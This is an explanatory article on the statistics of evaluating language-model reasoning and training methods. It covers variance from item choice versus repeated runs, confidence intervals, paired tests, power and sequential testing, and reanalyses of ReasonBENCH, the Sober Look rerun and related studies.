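A repeat would have new runs, and it might also have new items. Let p_i be the chance that a method solves item i in a single run. If an experimenter runs the method K times on n items, and all attempts are independent, the variance of the average score is

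Var(score) = Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nK)

The first term comes from the choice of items, since another set might contain more easy ones. The second comes from variation between runs. The quantity p_i(1 − p_i) is zero for an item that the method always or never solves, and 0.25 for one that it solves half the time.

More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a benchmark has 30 items, and the chances of solving them range evenly from 0 to 1. Then Var(p_i) is 1/12 and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is 1/6. These are the standard errors in percentage points:

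| Runs | From the choice of items | From the runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

Ten runs of 30 items take 300 attempts and give a standard error of 5.8 points. One attempt at each of 300 different items would reduce it to 2.9 points.

The first term doesn't apply if the experimenter cares only about these 30 items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Most readers of a benchmark table want to know how a method does on problems like those in the benchmark, so they need both terms.

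### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate both terms at once. The experimenter first averages the K scores for each item to get s_i, then calculates

SE = √(Var(s_i)/n)

The 95% confidence interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

A common mistake is to pool all nK attempts as if they were separate items. With 30 items and ten runs, pooling gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The correct figure is 5.8 points for a claim about new items and 2.4 points for a claim about the same 30.

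Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this mistake on 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times per prompt. The typical pooled interval was half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same problems. When the intervals allowed for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

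Items can also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE_clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c (Σ_(i in c) (s_i − s̄))² )

Here c is a group and s̄ is the average score. In a comparison of reasoning methods, a group could be several questions about one document. On DROP, the formula gave 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations directly from the output of EleutherAI's harness or HELM.

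The factor of 1.96 assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this assumption fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and all six ReasonBENCH tasks are in that range. For example, Fleet of Agents solved all 50 sonnet tasks in every run of one experiment, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. An exact binomial interval for 50 successes in 50 attempts is 93% to 100%. Rerunning the same 50 items can't narrow that interval if the goal is to estimate accuracy on new items.

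### Two methods on the same items

Two methods usually have trouble with many of the same puzzles, and an experimenter can use this to compare them more precisely. Suppose method A solves 50 of 100 puzzles and method B solves 60. Both solve 44, A alone solves 6, and B alone solves 16.

If the experimenter ignores which puzzles each method solved, the 10-point difference has a standard error of √((0.25 + 0.24)/100), or 7.0 points, and a 95% interval from −4 to 24. A paired analysis instead subtracts A's score from B's on each puzzle, which gives +1 for 16 puzzles, −1 for 6 and 0 for the rest. These differences have a variance of 0.21, so the standard error is 4.6 points and the interval runs from 1 to 19.

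With K runs of each method, the variance of the difference is

Var(p_A,i − p_B,i)/n + (E[p_A,i(1 − p_A,i)] + E[p_B,i(1 − p_B,i)])/(nK)

Pairing the items reduces the uncertainty from the choice of items but not from variation between runs, although giving both methods the same random samples can reduce that too. Variation between runs therefore accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty in a paired comparison than in a single score.

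Wang found that this share is usually more than half when two language models answer the same questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models that each solve about half would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Zhou and colleagues see much less value in repeated runs. They calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for their median model and 23% for the most variable one. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so there was little variation between runs for averaging to remove.

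The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues' figures are for a single model's score, where most of the noise comes from the choice of problems, and Wang's are for paired differences. The studies also used different temperatures. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models. On the code benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that the problems contributed more noise at a temperature of 0.2 and the runs contributed more at 0.8. Both studies compared models rather than reasoning methods, so someone comparing methods should estimate both sources of noise from a few pilot runs.

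Lowering the temperature to avoid repeated runs can backfire. Miller considers true-or-false questions for which a model's chances of answering correctly range evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance across questions, Var(p_i), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is then as uncertain as before, and more runs no longer reduce that uncertainty.

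### Detecting a five-point gap

Power is the chance that an experiment detects a gap that really exists. If σ is the standard deviation of a method's score between runs on the same items, and δ is the true gap between two methods, each method needs about

K = 2(z_(α/2) + z_β)² σ²/δ²

runs. For a 5% risk of a false positive and 90% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 1.28. With a standard deviation of 4 points and a gap of 5 points, K = 2 × 10.5 × 16/25 = 13.4, so each method needs 14 runs. A t-test, which allows for having to estimate σ from the same runs, needs 15.

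Here are the numbers for other gaps from the simple formula:

| True gap | Runs per method, σ = 2 points | Runs per method, σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 4 |
| 5 points | 4 | 14 |
| 3 points | 10 | 38 |
| 2 points | 22 | 85 |
| 1 point | 85 | 337 |

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They tested three models in two scaffolds, at two temperatures each, with ten runs per configuration. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. A 2-point improvement based on one run of each agent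 is therefore little evidence that the new agent is better.

These calculations are about a gap on the same items. To detect a gap that would also hold for new items, Miller's formula gives the number of items:

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ²

Here ω² is Var(p_A,i − p_B,i), and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single attempt by each method. Suppose both methods' chances again range evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Then ω² is 1/12, and σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6. On 100 items, this gives a run standard deviation of 4.1 points for each method, close to the example above.

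To detect a 5-point gap with 90% power, the experimenter would need 1,752 items with one run, 451 with 14 runs, and 351 even with unlimited runs. In this example, 14 runs on 100 items are roughly enough to establish the gap on those items, but even unlimited runs on them would not be enough to show that the gap generalises to other items.

In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes 969 questions if there is no run variance. The correct number is 727, because Miller sets ω² to 1/9, but the stated assumptions, which are the same as here, make it 1/12. In a second example, with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected variance, the gap falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so repeated runs are slightly more useful than the paper suggests.

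All of this requires an estimate of σ. The standard deviation of a few total scores is a poor one, since five runs give it a relative error of about 35%. Wang recommends using the item-level scores instead:

σ² = (1/n) × average over items of [K/(K − 1)] × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

Here p̂_i is the share of runs that solved item i. Suppose that in three runs on 100 puzzles, 70 puzzles have the same outcome every time and 30 have one run that disagrees with the other two. Each of the 30 contributes 1.5 × 2/9 = 1/3, so the average over all 100 is 0.1 and σ is √(0.1/100), or 3.2 points. This estimate is valid only if the items vary independently within a run.

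### ReasonBENCH's thirty runs

In the main ReasonBENCH experiments, Potamitis and colleagues tested ten methods on GPT-4.1 Nano and separately tested twelve models with direct prompts. They ran each method and each model up to 30 times on each of the six tasks. Average scores for the methods ranged from 0.095 for depth-first Tree of Thoughts to 0.455 for Fleet of Agents. The gap between the highest and lowest model averages was wider, at 0.63.

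They also measured how the median width of the 95% intervals fell as they added runs, in percentage points:

| Runs | Methods | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 5 | about 5 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 3.19 |
| 30 | 1.70 | 1.85 |

Tripling the number of independent runs should divide the width by √3, or about 1.7. It did for models, but for methods it divided the width by only 1.3, perhaps because the first ten runs happened to vary less than the later ones.

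The intervals come from resampling the runs with the items held fixed, so they cover only the second term of the variance formula. Fleet of Agents leads breadth-first Tree of Thoughts by 4 points. If both averages had an interval 1.7 points wide, the standard error of the difference would be 0.6 points, and the lead on these items would be beyond doubt. The lead is less certain for new items, because the choice of items also adds error. If Var(p_i) were 0.1 on every task and the two methods' chances of success had a correlation of 0.5, that choice alone would give the difference a standard error of about 1.5 points. A 4-point lead would still be good evidence that Fleet of Agents is better on tasks like these.

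Potamitis and colleagues give an odd argument for 30 runs. They wanted to detect a 5-point gap with 90% power, and calculated that this requires a standard deviation across runs of at most 2.1 points. They expected about 4 points in noisy cases. They then showed that nine runs are enough to demonstrate that a standard deviation of 4 points exceeds 2.1, but detecting the 5-point gap at that standard deviation takes 14 or 15. Thirty runs are enough for both, and can detect gaps down to about 3.4 points when the standard deviation is 4.

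The expectation of 4 points was reasonable for the noisiest cases, since nine combinations of method and task and ten of model and task had a standard deviation of at least 4 points.

### What a 77% win rate means

Potamitis and colleagues also report head-to-head win rates, the chance that a random run of one system scores higher than a random run of another. Two of these rates on HotpotQA are 77% and 88%. A reader who runs each system once would therefore get the wrong order or a tie 23% and 12% of the time, respectively.

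If both systems' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by δ, the win rate is

P(A beats B) = Φ(δ/(σ√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since Φ(0.74) is 0.77, a win rate of 77% corresponds to a gap δ of 0.74 × √2 × σ, or about 1.05 run standard deviations. A win rate of 88% corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations.

The order of the averages can be clear even when the win rate is modest. With 30 runs of each system, a gap of 1.05σ is about four standard errors. With only five runs of each, the averages would still be in the right order about 95% of the time. Detecting the gap with 90% power takes about 20 runs of each system, because the observed difference must be large enough to be statistically significant as well as in the right direction.

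### Run Noise and Global Noise

Two further measures summarise how much a system's scores vary. Potamitis and colleagues first put the tasks on a common scale. For run i on task b, they calculate

z_(i,b) = (x_(i,b) − μ_b)/σ_b

where x is the score, and μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of all systems' scores on that task. Then, for one system:

Run Noise = average over tasks b of Var_i(z_(i,b))

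Global Noise = Var over all runs i and tasks b of z_(i,b)

Suppose a method always scores one standard deviation above the mean on three tasks and one below it on the other three. Its Run Noise is zero, because its scores don't change between runs, but its Global Noise is about 1. Global Noise therefore mostly measures how uneven a method is across tasks. A specialised but perfectly repeatable method could have a worse Global Noise than an erratic one with similar averages on every task.

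Run Noise measures only how much the total score differs between runs. If a method solves 50 of 100 puzzles in every run, but different ones each time, its Run Noise is zero. A method that always fails also gets zero. Both measures also depend on which other systems are in the experiment, because those systems affect σ_b. Adding one very weak method would increase σ_b and make all the others look steadier.

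Some of the published values also don't follow the formulas. Global Noise includes the variation within tasks, so with 30 runs of each of six tasks, Run Noise could exceed it by at most about 3%. Yet in the main tables, Run Noise is larger than Global Noise. The table of model costs also gives DeepSeek R1 a Run Noise of 0.209 and a Global Noise of 0.020. Elsewhere in the appendix, Run Noise has a range of 0.038 across methods and Global Noise a range of 0.917, which is consistent with the formulas. Until someone recalculates the tables, the confidence intervals are a safer guide to stability.

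### The residual quarter

Potamitis and colleagues also divide the variance of item-level scores by source: the task, the system, the item, the repeat, token usage, and how particular systems do on particular tasks and items. Repeat effects account for only 1.2% and 0.6% of the variance in the two experiments. About a quarter is residual, which they treat as unexplained.

Results on individual puzzles can change a lot between runs even when the repeat effect is small, because a repeat effect raises or lowers the scores of a whole run, as a server fault might. Suppose a method has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles and happens to solve exactly 50 in each of two runs. The repeat effect is zero, although about half the puzzles have switched between solved and unsolved.

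The decomposition has no separate term for chance variation on single items. Each combination of system, item and run has only one score, so this variation ends up in the residual, except for any that token usage accounts for. The residual therefore contains most or all of E[p_i(1 − p_i)], the quantity that determines how many runs a comparison needs.

The published interval widths give a rough estimate of how much of the residual run-to-run chance explains. For methods, a median width of 1.70 points after 30 runs implies a run standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With 100 items, E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is then 100 × 0.024², or about 0.057. The methods solved about 29% of the items on average, so the total variance of the 0 and 1 scores is about 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.21. Run-to-run chance on single items would then account for about 27% of the total variance, close to the whole residual.

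This estimate uses a median where an average would be better, and it treats every task as having 100 items, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the residual is largely the variance one would expect if each system had a fixed chance of solving each item. The decomposition can't identify the physical cause of this variance, such as token sampling or rounding on the server.

Potamitis and colleagues list a within-problem decomposition as future work. They have up to 30 scores per item, so they could already calculate E[p_i(1 − p_i)] directly and subtract it from the residual.

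### When thirty runs cost too much

Thirty runs were affordable for ReasonBENCH because GPT-4.1 Nano is cheap. With a stronger model and a tree search, one run might use up the whole budget.

Testing more items is often a better use of the money than repeating runs. Thirty runs on 100 HotpotQA questions take 3,000 attempts per method. HotpotQA contains many thousands of questions, so the experimenter could instead try 3,000 questions once each. If a method's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this reduces the standard error of its estimated accuracy on new questions from 3.0 percentage points to 0.9.

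This advice needs adjusting if new items are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

K* = √( (E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/Var(p_i)) × (c_p/c_g) )

Here c_p is the cost of a new problem and c_g the cost of an attempt. On their programming problems, the ratio of the two variances was about 0.28. If a new problem costs $10 and an attempt costs 10 cents, K* is √(0.28 × 10/0.10), or about five runs. In ReasonBENCH, breadth-first Tree of Thoughts cost 81 times as much as direct answering. The same increase would raise the 10-cent attempt to about $8 and push K* below one, so the experimenter should run each problem once and buy more problems. Two or three pilot runs are still useful for estimating the variances, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

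Experimenters can also save money by stopping early, but they need a stopping rule designed for it. An ordinary test has a 5% risk of a false positive if they check the result once, but about 14% if they check up to five times and stop at the first significant result. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times. Intervals with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

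A group-sequential test fixes in advance how many times the results will be checked, and each check uses a stricter threshold than a single test would. In Pocock's version with five checks, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to results for 206 vision-language models. Stopping once the confidence interval was within 2.5 points of the score on either side saved 80% of the evaluation. The savings were this large because the leaderboard combined 31 benchmarks and so had far more data than that precision required, unlike a task with 100 items.

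Khosravi and Huo's method lets the experimenter check the result after every item. For each pair of systems, A and B, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets a fixed share of the current total on each item that A will score higher than B. If A isn't better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. With bets of half the money, each item that only A solves multiplies the total by 1.5, and each item that only B solves halves it. Starting from one unit, eight items in a row that only A solves would bring the total to 25.6 units, enough to declare A better. The full method averages over several bet sizes and corrects for comparing many systems. The experimenter has to randomise the order of the items, but can drop a clearly weak system early and keep testing the others.

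Sequential testing saves the least when two systems perform similarly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that a test may then need almost all the items to separate them. Pairing still helps in such cases, and it uses only scores that the experimenter already has.

### When one run is enough

One run of each method is enough if the gap is very large. By the formula for K, this gives 90% power on the same items when the true gap is at least 4.6 run standard deviations, which is 18 points if the standard deviation is 4 points and 7 points if it is 1.5. The standard deviation has to come from earlier experiments, because one run isn't enough to estimate it.

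The original Tree of Thoughts result passes this test easily. GPT-4 solved 74 of the 100 puzzles with tree search and 4 with chain of thought. Even if run-to-run variation accounted for all the binomial uncertainty, the standard error of the difference would be only 4.8 points, compared with a gap of 70. The later drop from 74 to 69 could be chance, since by the same calculation the difference between two runs of the same search could have a standard deviation of up to about 6 points.

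One run per method can also detect a smaller gap if there are enough items. The item-by-item differences from a single run reflect both variation between items and randomness between attempts, so their standard error already includes both terms. In the earlier example, 1,752 items with one run each were enough to detect a 5-point gap and generalise it to new items. That design would show which method is better on average, but not how consistently either method solves the same item.

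## Published gains measured again under one protocol

Many papers report gains on small benchmarks from far fewer runs than these calculations require. Rerunning the published systems under equal conditions can show how much of a gain is real. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

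Their study compares training methods, which change the model itself, rather than reasoning methods. Most of the models had been trained with either reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers, or supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate worked solutions. A stronger model had written most of these solutions.

Papers on training methods and papers on reasoning methods both claim that a new score beats a baseline. In both, the score depends on seeds, prompts, parsers and output limits, so the study's findings about these settings should roughly apply to reasoning methods too. The sizes of the training gains do not carry over.

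### Unequal conditions in the original papers

The original papers had measured AIME 2024 scores under very different conditions. These are some of the settings that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected:

| Model | Harness | Temperature | Token limit | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | – | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | verl | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | custom | 0.6 | 32,768 | 5 |
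| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | verl | 1 | 16,000 | 32 |
| LIMR | custom | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | custom | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |

SimpleRL-Zoo's published scores average 32 sampled attempts per problem, whereas Oat-Zero's come from a single greedy attempt with a token limit less than a fifth as large.

### How much each setting matters

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 different seeds and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs rather than a standard deviation. With independent attempts at 30 problems, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed 9.1 points, and none of the standard deviations for AIME 2024 in their final results is above 8.9.

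They call 30 runs a minimal standard for reliable averages, but elsewhere they recommend at least ten, and used ten themselves. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 1.6 points with ten runs and 0.9 with 30. Ten runs are enough to check a claimed gain of 10 to 15 points, but not a gain of 2 points.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8.

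Running the same models with the same seeds and settings on another computing cluster changed scores by up to 8%, even after averaging over several seeds. Rounding differences make single replies diverge, as explained earlier, but they shouldn't consistently favour one cluster. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The largest of many such differences would exceed 2.2 points by chance but probably wouldn't reach 8, so the clusters may also have differed in their software.

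S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in the LightEval harness and 17.7% in the evalchemy harness, a difference that could easily be chance. Each score comes from three runs of 30 problems, so the gap is about 20 correct answers against 16 in 90 attempts. The other model in this test scored 26.6% in both harnesses.

Prompts had a more consistent effect. Models did best with a mathematics instruction inside their own chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Sending the bare question lowered scores, especially for models trained to follow instructions. Low limits on output length also reduced scores.

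### The rerun

For the rerun, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the software in a Docker container on rented cloud machines with one A100 GPU each. They ran every model ten times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, and three times on larger sets such as MATH500. They tuned temperature and top-p for each model, used its proper chat template, and extracted answers with a parser that recognises equivalent expressions. The token limit was 32,768, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math.

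Several scores were well below the published ones when measured again. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 fell from 46.7 to 29.7, FastCuRL from 43.1 to 36.3, DeepScaleR from 43.1 to 37.0, and II-Thought from 34.2 to 32.0.

All four started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and added reinforcement learning, as did STILL-3. The table shows their mean scores in the rerun, with standard deviations across runs. The gains over the starting model and their standard errors can be calculated from those figures.

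| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gain, 2024 (standard error) | Gain, 2025 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | – | – |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 1.0 (2.1) | 2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 3.3 (2.4) | 1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) |
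| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) |

DeepScaleR still showed a gain on both sets, although its AIME 2024 score was 6 points lower than published. A published score can therefore be too high even when the method helps.

The Open-RS gains nearly disappeared in the rerun. The original paper claimed gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the rerun's 95% interval for Open-RS3's gain on AIME 2024 is about −3 to 5 points, which rules out the original claim but not a small improvement.

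Luck alone probably doesn't explain Open-RS3's 17-point drop, which is 3.7 times the standard deviation of a single run. The developers may have published the best of several training checkpoints, or differences in the harness and prompts may have caused the drop. The rerun changed many conditions at once, so it can't show which one removed the gain.

### Are the study's conclusions too harsh?

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning on this starting model produced no meaningful improvement, but their own figures are more favorable to some of the methods. They list STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement, yet its gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors. They also write that FastCuRL's gains did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, but its gain there is 2.3 standard errors. These results are hardly evidence of no effect, although both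 calculations hold only for these problems and don't correct for testing many models.

The study's opening chart also shows that the gains fall inside the spread of the starting model's single runs. This is a poor test of whether a gain is real, because the average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's gain, which the study accepts as real, also falls inside the spread.

The evidence for overfitting is also uneven. Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that models trained with reinforcement learning had become too specialised to AIME 2024, because their gains shrank on the 2025 problems. For STILL-3, the gain shrank by 4.3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which could be chance. The evidence is stronger for LIMR. It raised the 2024 score of its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 20.7 to 30.7, but scored 7.8 on the 2025 problems, compared with 8.7 for the starting model.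 Overfitting could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the 2025 problems, since the starting model solved fewer than three of the 30.

The gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better when measured again. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3 on AIME 2024 and 7.3 on AIME 2025. OpenThinker, which was fine-tuned on worked solutions, scored 30.5 and 26.0, and OpenThinker2 scored 53.0 and 41.0. These gains are far too large to be due to chance.

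These results don't show that supervised fine-tuning is the better algorithm. Fine-tuning used worked solutions from stronger models, while reinforcement learning had only the model's own attempts to learn from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had also already been fine-tuned this way, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a less trained model. For example, Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 64.3 to 79.4.

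Tuning the sampling settings for each model can inflate scores, just as picking the best of several prompts can. With eleven equally good temperatures, ten runs at each and a standard deviation of 5 points per run, the best average would be about 2.5 points too high. Tuning every model the same way should inflate all their scores, but it inflates them more for models whose results vary more between runs. The study's recommendations don't mention tuning on separate questions.

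### Baselines that started too low

A gain can also look too large because the starting model's score is too low. In a 2025 analysis of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the papers' baseline scores with those from official releases and from the Sober Look rerun. Most of the papers reported much lower baselines, and in several cases the trained model scored below the official or rerun score of its starting model. They suspect that the papers' prompts, parsers, temperatures and output limits lowered the baselines. If so, training may mainly have taught the models the expected answer format, which a better prompt could have done without any training.

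Their best-known target was *Spurious Rewards*, which found that random rewards, unrelated to whether an answer was correct, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper gives the baseline as 49.4, compared with 64.3 in the rerun. Measured from 64.3, the gains would be only 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with rewards for correct answers. The first gain would be less than half the second, instead of nearly three quarters of it.

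However, this subtraction mixes two evaluation setups. A better prompt or parser might have raised the trained models' scores too, in which case the true gains would be larger. Settling this requires testing the models from before and after training in the same setup. Chandak and colleagues instead compared published numbers. Their analysis is also not independent of the rerun, since Prabhu helped lead both.

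The Spurious Rewards team replied to the criticism by saying that their results hold across several prompts. Their *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* also reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text also beat the prompt from the Sober Look rerun.

The reply supports their claim that this model behaves oddly, but it also strengthens the criticism. If nonsense in the prompt adds 19 points without any training, a 21-point gain from training on random rewards is weak evidence of better reasoning. The version published at ICML 2026 still reports the original gains and attributes them to a term in the training algorithm that limits the size of updates. This term can strengthen the model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information.

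Another of the seven papers did change its main claim. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0 to 73.6 by training it on a single problem. In the conference version, they add that 8.6 points of this gain go beyond format correction, so the other 29 points could come from teaching the model to format its answers correctly.

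The low baseline doesn't affect the comparison between training sets. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6, the same score as training on just one of them, and both trained models went through the same evaluation. Similarly, a badly prompted baseline exaggerates a reasoning method's gain over direct answering but doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between two search methods.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found similar problems. When they matched budgets, prompts and dataset versions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. They also describe a way to raise scores that has little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions in a factual test without a usable answer, while a version fine-tuned on reasoning left only 76. On questions that both attempted, their accuracy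 was almost identical, at 17.4% and 17.5%. A score over all questions would favour the fine-tuned model because it attempted more of them.

### Another training run, another score

Ten evaluation runs of one trained model don't show whether the training would work again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested this while teaching models to reason in Greek. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times on the same data, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the initial values of the added weights. They then tested each version on 1,000 Greek questions with greedy decoding:

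| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Replies without the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores differed by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe the researchers had measured. This test invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One was that selecting training examples for well-structured reasoning helped. In a controlled comparison, training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, and training on the same number of random examples gave 69.0.

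Three runs are too few to estimate the usual size of this variation precisely. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the runs were almost equal, so the variation may come from an occasional bad run rather than steady noise. The average covers mathematics, common sense and logic. If the three count equally, the lower logic score accounts for about 7 points of the 7.5-point difference between seeds 42 and 43. The bad run also omitted the requested answer line far more often, so some of the loss may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

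Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 training runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They could not do that many runs in either case. One accuracy effect did hold up, a difference of 6.9 points linked to a second phase of training. It is smaller than the gap between the best and worst seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models rather than a single pair.

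*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) also found substantial, though smaller, variation between training seeds. Text-overlap scores had a standard deviation of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds, which was about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of test items.

Reasoning methods that leave the model unchanged have no training seed, but some have a stage much like training, such as an automatic search for the best prompt. Running the chosen prompt thirty times doesn't show whether another search would find one as good, so an experimenter has to repeat the search as well.

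### What later training work has overtaken

The Sober Look results for particular models still hold, but those models were small, and the leading models have since nearly solved the benchmarks used. The paper's broader conclusion, that reinforcement learning still lacked a reliable and scalable recipe, is out of date.

Tu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is effective where a program can check the answers, even with strict controls. They cite work in which longer training produced solutions that repeated sampling from the starting model did not. In the Greek study, reinforcement learning cut the share of replies without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%, while a control with random rewards showed no such improvement. That control rules out the effect described in *Spurious Rewards*, although the gain is in following a format rather than in reasoning.

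Models have also improved on problems they could not have memorised. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held that year. It found substantial progress in mathematics and confirmed that leaked problems had inflated scores on earlier benchmarks.

It is less clear how much of a training gain extra attempts could provide instead. In the Sober Look study, DeepScaleR scored 9.0 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. The lead was 0.2 points when a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts was correct. On AIME 2025, the same change in scoring reduced the lead from 4.4 points to 2.2. A reasoning method that sampled the starting model ten times could in principle recover much of the gain, but only if it could select the correct answer.

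### Search and agent methods

ReasonBENCH tested ten reasoning methods under one protocol, but mostly on a newer model than the original papers used, so it can't show whether their published gains were accurate. *FML-bench* (2026) similarly compares six AI research agents on 18 tasks, all with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 100 steps, but with only three runs per task.

The closest parallel to the Sober Look study comes from evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly rewrites programs and the software keeps the better ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, all with GPT-5 mini. It ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, whereas papers in this area usually report one run, or at most three.

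Users of these methods want the best program from any run, so the useful score is the expected best of k runs. The researchers calculated it from the stored results for every k from 1 to 40, without further model calls. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, the ranking depended on k:

| Method | Expected score, 1 run | Best score, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
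| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

AdaEvolve is the best choice for someone who can do only one run, while EvoX ranked first with forty. Both rankings are correct, but a paper that reports results for only one number of runs doesn't show that the ranking depends on that number.

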